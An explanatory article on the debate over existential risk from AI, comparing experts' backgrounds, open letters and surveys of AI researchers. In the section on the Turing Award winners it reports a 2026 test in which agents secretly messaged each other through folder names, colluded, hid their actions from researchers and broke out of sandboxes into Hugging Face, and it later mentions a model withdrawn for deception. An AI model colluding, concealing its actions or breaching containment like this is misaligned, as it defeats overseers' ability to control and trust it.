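# Expertise and background among AI risk sceptics and proponents, and what they show about who is right

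## What is being compared: positions, backgrounds and evidence

Researchers, company executives, philosophers and campaigners disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces today's camps to a mailing list of the mid-1990s, but most of the public first heard the argument only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People who take the danger seriously and people who doubt it tend to come from different professions and to have read different things, and each side holds this against the other. Similar training does not guarantee agreement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, but eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps from the news agency AFP, lists Hinton and Bengio among those who raise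 the alarm and LeCun among those who find it overblown. Whether a speaker's background helps to settle who is right depends on what the sides disagree about and on how the background came to be associated with the belief.

### What proponents fear, and where sceptics part from them

The catastrophe in question is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a loss of human control over the future that is about as severe and permanent. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues set out the usual argument, drawing on its proponents' statements. Many experts expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would surpass the best human minds in every field. AI that does AI research would speed up this progress. Alignment is the problem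 of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and proponents do not expect researchers to solve it in time. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would outplan anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off, and that it would eventually divert resources people need to live, since nearly any goal takes energy and hardware.

None of this has to happen suddenly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both AI systems actively undermining control measures and people passively ceding control, in either case with no clear path to regaining it.

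A sceptic can reject any one of these steps, and it matters which. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They used several large language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast into premises. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, causal claims made up 28.6 per cent of the premises but 40.1 per cent of the underlying disagreements, and forecasts made up 10.7 per cent of the premises but 25.7 per cent of the disagreements. Present facts made up 19.0 per cent of the disagreements, about half their share of the premises.

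One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether anyone could repair a catastrophic failure afterwards. The percentages are rough, because the sample is the guest list of one podcast and the language models filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid. But if the pattern holds, detailed knowledge of today's systems settles less of the dispute than one might think, because the two sides largely share it.

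### The names for the sides

A proponent of AI risk argues that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The word "proponent" can confuse newcomers. The web page for Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), for example, uses "proponents of AI" to mean people who welcome the technology. A sceptic thinks the risk is very small, too remote, or badly argued for, and may hold one of these views without the others.

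"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile name for a proponent who thinks catastrophe likely. Some writers apply it much more widely than others. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* reserves it for people who believe humanity is almost certainly doomed, and puts "worriers" in a separate camp. eNCA applies it to nearly everyone who warns about AI, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 per cent, according to a list reproduced by Amadori and colleagues. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objects that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

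An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible. The usual reason, according to the magazine Prospect, is that AI will save lives, so delaying it would let people die. Fortune (2023) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

### Why a single line misleads

People's fear of extinction from AI often does not match how much they want restraint. Journalists often place people on a single line from doomers to accelerationists, which works only if the two match. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), for example, introduces the dispute through two chief executives: Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense.

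*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a group of "reformers" who strongly object to talk of extinction. They want regulators to deal with harm that AI already does, such as racial bias in policing. They would be near Andreessen on the line from sceptics to proponents of AI risk, even though he opposes most of what they ask for.

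Researchers with these concerns usually belong to what *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls the AI-ethics community, as distinct from the AI-safety community, which worries about existential threats. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to thinkers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They also examined collaboration in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. The fields overlap more than that figure suggests, since 51 per cent of these authors had work that matched keywords from both. Still, an ethics researcher and a venture capitalist may both count as sceptics of extinction risk while having no training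 or legal aims in common.

People who believe in very powerful AI do not necessarily want to slow its development. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents, like people who fear extinction, expect superintelligence within years, but expect its operators to keep control of it. Some adherents conclude that the United States and its allies must build it first.

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the line with three clusters. Doomers fear that AI will end the world. Boosters, a wider group than accelerationists, fear that panic and overregulation will stop AI from saving it. Realists, among whom the post counts the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, worry about what powerful people will do with AI. On each of these questions two of the groups line up against the remaining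 one:

| Question | Doomers | Boosters | Realists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existential risk a pressing worry? | Yes | No | No |
| Is something like AGI likely within a few years? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is too little regulation a greater danger than too much? | Yes | No | Yes |

The post's example is the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, LeCun and Mitchell against. Karl von Wendt, who openly favoured the motion, tabulated each speaker's position in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. LeCun held that superintelligence is possible, though important elements are missing, and that people will keep it docile. Mitchell held that AI will remain below human level for a long time. These views do not support each other, because if Mitchell was right, LeCun's assurances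 about control were irrelevant, so it is a mistake to count the pair as two experts in favour of one position.

Later events bear on them differently too. By February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, could report that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while they still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Progress of this kind counts against Mitchell's forecast. It hardly touches LeCun's claim about control. (The audience's support for the motion slipped from 67 to 64 per cent, which means little, since the voting system broke down and the organisers had to collect the second vote by email.)

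Three clusters are probably still too few. Readers of the LessWrong post objected that it left out people such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who publicly express fear of existential risk but build AI anyway. One reader pointed out that people who think AI is neither moving fast nor very dangerous mostly stay out of the discussion, so a survey of those who speak up will undercount them. The post's author also conceded that the clusters describe positions better than they describe people. Mitchell, for example, accepted existential risk as a possibility in an interview the author heard after the debate, but ranked it below other problems.

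### Kinds of background

The experts in this dispute come from several occupations, which prepare them for different parts of it. Machine learning researchers study how systems learn and what new methods might make possible, which bears on how fast capability could grow. Engineers who build systems and keep them running for real users learn how those systems fail and what it takes to repair them. Safety researchers study the narrower question of how an AI system might come to pursue goals its developers never intended, or evade the people who oversee it.

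Forecasters are skilled at estimating probabilities, which they practise on questions whose answers become known by a set date, but they may know little about computing. Philosophers check whether conclusions follow from their premises and study what people owe to future generations. Social scientists study how companies and states use technology, and many of the realists base their arguments on this work. Executives and investors know what firms are likely to build and sell, and usually have a financial stake in it.

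One person can have several of these backgrounds. In *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, the podcast version of the Munk Debate, the organisers introduced LeCun as both a professor at New York University and a vice-president of Meta. AI researchers also differ among themselves. Justen reports that 71 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry and 20 per cent into academia, whereas the split was roughly equal in 2011. Justen also reports that many academics doubt industry claims that AGI will arrive soon.

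A credential in any of these fields is different from knowledge of the matter in dispute. Von Wendt wrote that Bengio and Tegmark had "years of alignment research" on their side. Bengio replied that he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently started to write on the subject. Von Wendt had also given 10 to 50 per cent as the probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio said that this estimate was for superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers in reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom eNCA describes as a self-taught theorist, has spent two decades on the matter in dispute.

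Knowing the literature does not make someone right. Von Wendt complained that LeCun and Mitchell seemed unfamiliar with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A commenter accepted the thesis but pointed out that it concerns only what is possible. It does not establish how likely anyone is to build such a system, so a person could know the thesis thoroughly and remain a sceptic.

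### When a fact about a speaker is evidence

Suppose a town wants to know whether its bridge is unsafe. An engineer who inspects it would report a fault 80 per cent of the time if the bridge were unsafe and 20 per cent of the time if it were sound. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so for the engineer's report of a fault it is 80/20, or 4. If the engineer reports a fault, the town should multiply its earlier odds that the bridge is unsafe by 4, so odds of 1 to 4 become even. Then a salesman from a repair firm also calls the bridge unsafe. The salesman would have said this 90 per cent of the time in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the town's odds should not change.

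A ratio of 1 means that the salesman's pitch should be left out of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the bridge is sound. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a social media campaign that makes this mistake by concluding from the money behind AI safety groups that their concerns have no basis in reality. Johnston grants that powerful interest groups deserve scepticism, and points to the industry insiders who promote the backlash. If the campaign and Johnston are both right about the money, listeners should discount a good deal of what they hear from either side, but this doesn't change the size of the risk.

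For AI nobody knows the equivalents of the 80 and the 20. To guess at them, one has to ask why people with a given background believe what they believe, and there are four main routes:

- Knowledge: if training gives people evidence or arguments that others lack, their belief depends partly on how things really are, and it should move an outsider's odds.
- Selection: if people who already fear AI go into AI safety, and people who find the fear silly stay away, then the worry in that field shows mostly who joined it.
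- Practical experience: years of work with real systems are evidence about conditions like the ones the person worked in, and weaker evidence about machines of a new kind.
- Incentives: salary, shares, grants and reputation can lead people to assert something, or sincerely believe it, whether or not it is true, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

The same experience can give people knowledge of a real harm and a reason to enter one field rather than another. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* remarks that many leading reformers are women or people of colour, and that insight into how it feels to be treated badly by an algorithm often motivates them. *Measuring the Machine* counts financial interests among the causes of the split between the ethics and safety communities, but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only cause.

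## Prominent voices, signed statements and the communities behind them

### One prize, three winners

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. LeCun did postdoctoral work with Hinton in Toronto, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Yet they disagree about whether AI endangers humanity, which suggests that this kind of knowledge cannot settle the question. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun is still the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. In a list of estimates that Amadori and colleagues take from Wikipedia, Hinton puts the probability of extinction at 50 per cent and LeCun puts it at zero.

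Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger and has since won a Nobel Prize in physics, worries about subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts in pursuing the goal it was given. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would work out that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton therefore does not think that more intelligence always makes matters worse, but he expects that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. *‘Godfather’ of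 artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he was still warning that companies are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that humanity is already losing control of AI and that the technology needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He thinks the main threat comes from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have since given it 300 million Canadian dollars. He was still warning of "huge dangers" in late November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

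LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, covered in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), he gave two reasons for not fearing an AI takeover. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, since outside mathematics and software development it only replays knowledge that people have accumulated. He also said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But his exception for mathematics and software is important, because those skills are much of what an AI would need to speed up AI research, and a good part of the proponents' argument depends on that step.

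The three have also commented on the same recent events. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of the newsletter from Andrew Ng's education company, describes a July 2026 OpenAI test in which each agent had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart discovered they could leave each other messages in the names of folders on an internal service. They assigned each other work, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that agents in such incidents do "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Hinton stresses that the agents worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. Bengio likewise writes about agents that collude against explicit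 instructions.

These accounts are partly compatible, since a sandbox can leak while the agents inside it misbehave. LeCun's claim about obedience fits the record less well, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others without being asked. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. Sceptics and proponents have long disagreed about whether it would also contain a far more capable system, and an incident with today's agents cannot settle that.

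Bengio's own history tells more than a head count of two against one. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and he calls this motivated reasoning. ChatGPT changed his mind by showing him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He had the same training and the same prize before and after, so neither can explain the belief. What he describes is partly new evidence and partly the collapse of a comfortable excuse. It is also one man's account of his own mind, given years later and in an essay that urges researchers to quit the leading AI companies. LeCun saw ChatGPT too and stayed where he was. He has a psychological story of his own, in which adherents of effective altruism working at the AI companies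 suffer from "paranoia". (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them give AI risk a high priority.)

### Researchers outside the trio

Other prominent AI researchers divide in much the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the textbook from which many of the field's students learned AI. *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit*, a German news report from June 2026, quotes his warning that humanity is losing control of the technology. Later that year, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive. Russell responded, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He shares the concern in that headline about the longer term.

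Andrew Ng helped to start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the online course company Coursera. In September 2026 he called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century. Hinton's estimate of 50 per cent is five million times as high. The two figures may cover different periods, but a small difference in what the two men know about neural networks can hardly explain a gap that large.

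Ng also says that the industry stokes fear to gain publicity and shape regulation in its favour. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, looked into the latest wave of warnings and found imitation rather than coordination. Even if Ng were right about the motive, that would not justify an estimate of one in 10 million.

Melanie Mitchell has studied AI and human cognition for four decades and works at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Her position is harder to classify than her side in the Munk Debate suggests. In Riley (2026), an interview titled *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she says that science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. She dislikes talk of "devious" or "scheming" systems, and doubts that large language models yet have the inner models of the world they would need to cope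 with novelty. But she has worries similar to those of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who warned in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust machines too much and hand control to them in harmful ways. This is close to the passive loss of control that the Singapore Consensus counts as a danger. Mitchell also takes the polarisation among researchers as a sign of how uncertain things are.

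The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects mainly to how proponents argue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. A year earlier they had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. That argument applies to Ng's estimate of one in 10 million as much as to Hinton's 50 per cent.

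### Voices without a career in machine learning

Each camp also relies on people who never made a career of machine learning research. The best known on the worried side are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the chance of extinction as above 95 per cent. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a bestseller. Bostrom trained mainly in philosophy, with some physics and computational neuroscience. He named the "orthogonality thesis", and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people would live if AI solved their problems, so he has also worked seriously on the good outcome.

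Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, stands between the camps. In Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he accepts that AI already does harm and poses many real risks, and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. He says that even if a machine had the motive and the intelligence, one would still have to explain how it would kill every human, and he finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak on this point.

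Marcus ties this to expertise. He sees little reason to think that people at AI companies understand how the world works beyond their technical field, and says that those who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how war works. His point has some merit, since an extinction scenario depends on logistics, weapons and biology as well as software. But it also applies to most participants in the dispute, including Marcus, whose training is in psychology, which is no closer to military science than computing is. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. If that were true in general, it would be a reason to discount LeCun and Ng as well as the people Ball is criticising.

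Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, made his name in the 1990s with the web browsers Mosaic and Netscape and then became a venture capitalist. In 2023 he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not a living thing with motives. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of the same year, Prospect reports, accuses people who worry about things like "tech ethics" and "risk management" of wishing for more suffering and death. In these statements he mostly argues that delay would do harm, and he says little about how learning systems behave, which is where Hinton and Bengio see the problem.

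Guillaume Verdon is a physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and then founded a chip company, Extropic. He helped start the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. He bases the movement's ideas partly on thermodynamics and believes civilisation should grow by capturing and using ever more energy. This is a view about physics and values, and experience building machine learning systems would not by itself lead someone to it.

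A common stereotype has it that engineers doubt the risk and philosophers worry about it. The twelve people above fit it badly:

| Main training or work | Warn of catastrophe | Doubt it, or doubt the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | LeCun, Ng, Mitchell |
| Other computer science | | Narayanan |
| Cognitive science or physics | | Marcus, Verdon |
| Philosophy or independent theory | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | |
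| Software business and investing | | Andreessen |

The AI researchers split evenly. The philosophers' row would be less uniform if it included David Thorstad, who has argued at length that writers on existential risk exaggerate the danger. Worried engineers are also easy to find. Paul Christiano, who co-created the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, appears on Amadori and colleagues' list at 50 per cent. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

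There may be a weaker pattern in the kind of work they have done. Several of the doubters have spent years building or selling products, while Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have worked mostly on theory. But Hinton spent a decade at Google, and twelve people are far too few to test the idea. All twelve are also famous, and reporters look for strong opinions, so a researcher who puts the risk at 3 per cent and finds the question confusing is unlikely to become well known.

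### What a list of signatures can show

Campaigners have collected many signatures so as not to rely on a few famous names. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed it, but no laboratory paused.

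Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The three company heads were not among the initial signatories.

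Signing a statement commits a person only to its text. The 2023 sentence contains no probability, so someone who puts extinction at 1 per cent can sign it in good conscience, since even that chance would be an excellent reason for a global priority. Signing the pause letter is weaker evidence still of a belief in extinction, because the letter mentioned several dangers, from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation, and asked for one policy. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, approached the first hundred or so signatories of the letter to find out why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they found that relatively few interviewees saw AI as a looming threat to humanity itself. More were troubled by the speed at which companies were competing. Many did not expect a pause to happen, and signed to draw attention to the problem. The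 interviews covered only people willing to talk and so cannot show what share of the whole list thought this way, but they do show that it would be a mistake to count the signatories as believers in extinction.

A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, and explained in Time magazine that it understated the danger and asked for too little. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign either, and said later that he had not wanted to criticise Google or others before he left. Marcus did sign, but three years later he listed the letter among the publicity successes of the "Doomers" whose influence he deplores. Someone judging by the signatures alone would have mistaken Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, for a sceptic, and Marcus, one of the Doomers' best-known critics, for their ally. In its first days the list also included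 LeCun, who had to point out that he had never signed.

The larger problem is that we can't tell from a list of signatories what share of the people asked agreed to sign. If 300 AI researchers sign a statement, they could be three-quarters of the 400 the organisers asked, or one in a hundred of 30,000. Those who didn't sign might have disagreed, missed the email or been put off by the wording. With an open web form, as for the pause letter, there is no fixed group of people asked.

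A statement would attract several hundred signatures whether 5 per cent or 50 per cent of a large field agreed with it, so the list of signatories barely changes the odds between those two possibilities. Organisers also choose whom to approach first, and well-known signatories attract others. Estimating how opinion is distributed requires a survey that selects respondents at random and reports how many refused.

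A list of signatures can disprove a universal claim. After May 2023 nobody could reasonably maintain that no leading AI researcher took extinction seriously, and a handful of signatures was enough to show that. Comparing the lengths of rival lists doesn't show which side is right. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, gathered more than 1,300 signatures for a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. That was more names than the extinction statement had at its launch, but it doesn't mean the sceptics were ahead.

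### The communities

Many of the people who organise, fund or sign such statements belong to a few overlapping communities, one of which is effective altruism. According to Prospect, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, reasons that if there is even a small chance that AI will destroy all future generations, preventing it deserves as high a priority as fighting climate change. Someone who accepts this reasoning can devote a career to AI risk while thinking that catastrophe is unlikely, so the number of effective altruists in the field is weak evidence of how probable its members think disaster is.

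The rationalists, another community, want to reason better and gathered around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays there. Prospect also reports that the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group effective altruism and rationalism with several related ideologies, including transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology. They coined the acronym TESCREAL as a criticism of the group, but Andreessen has adopted it for himself. If Gebru and Torres are right about these connections, doomers and accelerationists draw on much of the same intellectual tradition but reach opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI.

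The communities have surveyed themselves several times. The research group Rethink Priorities runs a recurring survey of effective altruists, whose respondents tend to be young. In the 2022 round, about two-thirds were men and about three-quarters were white. Respondents to LessWrong's own censuses have been even more heavily male, and computing is their most common line of work. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed roughly a hundred alignment researchers, who were also mostly men.

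All of these surveys relied on volunteers, who are probably more engaged than the typical member, so the percentages are approximate. The share of programmers on LessWrong is too large for this bias to explain, and it counts against the stereotype, because the community most associated with fear of AI consists largely of people who write software. It is also a problem for some proponents, because such a uniform readership could share blind spots as easily as knowledge, and most members presumably came to the forum because its outlook already appealed to them.

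Accelerationists are harder to describe. Many joined by adding "e/acc" to their names on social media, which takes almost no effort and which some people do as a joke. Self-described doomers are no easier to count, since many people who are called doomers reject the label. Neither group has a membership list from which a pollster could draw a random sample. A survey of either would have to rely on volunteers, and its figures for education or occupation would depend heavily on where the pollster had advertised.

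## What surveys of AI researchers show, group by group

AI researchers are easier to sample than doomers or accelerationists because they publish papers, and the names on those papers provide a rough list of the profession. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, drawn from such a list, in October 2023. Katja Grace, who led the work, belongs to AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that 4,260 researchers gave to a University College London team in June and July 2024. The best-known results of the two surveys seem to conflict. The typical respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, yet only about 3 per cent of those who answered in 2024 named existential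 risk as their greatest worry about AI.

### Who got the email, and who answered

Grace's team tried to email everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing, so the team then offered everyone $50.

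O'Donovan's team sampled more widely. They extracted 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI-related papers in an online preprint archive and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without payment. The archive also holds papers by scientists in other fields who apply AI and by social scientists who study it, and a quarter of the respondents said their job did not "mostly" involve AI. Grace's list probably contains few of the researchers who make up the realist camp, because none of its six venues specialises in AI ethics.

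The teams also counted their response rates differently. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6 per cent, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. But they analysed only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box, and those come to 4.3 per cent of the people invited. Grace, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the 2023 survey, accordingly puts the rival survey's rate at 4 per cent. Grace's own figure of 15 per cent counts everybody who answered at least one question, and it leaves 1,607 dead addresses out of the total. With every email sent as the base for both surveys, the comparison looks like this:

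| | 2023 survey (Grace) | 2024 survey (O'Donovan) |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Grace's survey had about three times the response rate of O'Donovan's, though O'Donovan's sample is bigger. Neither rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, and about 10 per cent was normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

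A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. This distortion, called non-response bias, is hard to measure because the opinions of those who didn't answer are unknown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's. Their median answer lay between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. Much of the gap presumably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, though the wording had also changed a little and AI had advanced for more than two years in between.

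### Where the 5 per cent comes from

The 5 per cent is a median, or middle answer, and Grace's team obtained it from more than one question. They asked every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of the worst. The median for that worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent.

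Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

| What the respondent put a probability on | Number asked | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

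The median for extinction caused by losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first cannot be more likely than the second. This inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People like round numbers, so the middle answer tends to be either 5 or 10, and a few people moving from one to the other can double the median. The shares in the last column differ by only four points between the two questions, which could well be chance. These shares are probably a better summary than the median. Around half of the respondents saw at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

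The averages also differ because a newspaper can accurately report either the mean or the median. On the first of these questions, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

Giving a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome doesn't put a respondent in either camp. Of all respondents, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least 5 per cent to an extremely good one. It is not obvious whether someone who expects AI to turn out well, but sees a one in twenty chance that it ends the human species, is a sceptic or a proponent.

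### Why only 3 per cent named it

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities, and 3,718 people answered. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

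This is a ranking, so it can't contradict a probability. Suppose a hundred people live below a dam. Each thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of bursting, but worries most about paying the rent. One pollster could correctly report that their median estimate is 5 per cent, and another that none of them named the dam as their greatest worry.

The 2023 survey contains some direct evidence that AI researchers put nearer and more familiar harms first, much as O'Donovan's respondents did a year later. Besides the questions about extinction, Grace's team asked 1,345 respondents, from the same pool that produced the 5 per cent figure, how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by public manipulation at 79 per cent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system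 with badly set goals came seventh when the scenarios were ordered by extreme concern.

The 3.4 per cent for existential risk also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12.0 per cent. One answer filed under safety was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which many people would call a worry about existential risk.

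That total is an upper limit, since one answer could count in several categories (the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137). The true share is between 4 and 12 per cent, and it may be near the top of that range. Four categories about how people use AI add up to 26.8 per cent, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of responses fell into at least one of them, so few responses overlapped. If the overlap was as small among the categories about powerful AI, about 11 per cent of respondents named at least one of those, slightly more than named malicious use. But not everybody who worries about "alignment" has extinction in mind. The example that O'Donovan and colleagues print for that category is about handing high-stakes decisions to AI whose aims nobody has checked.

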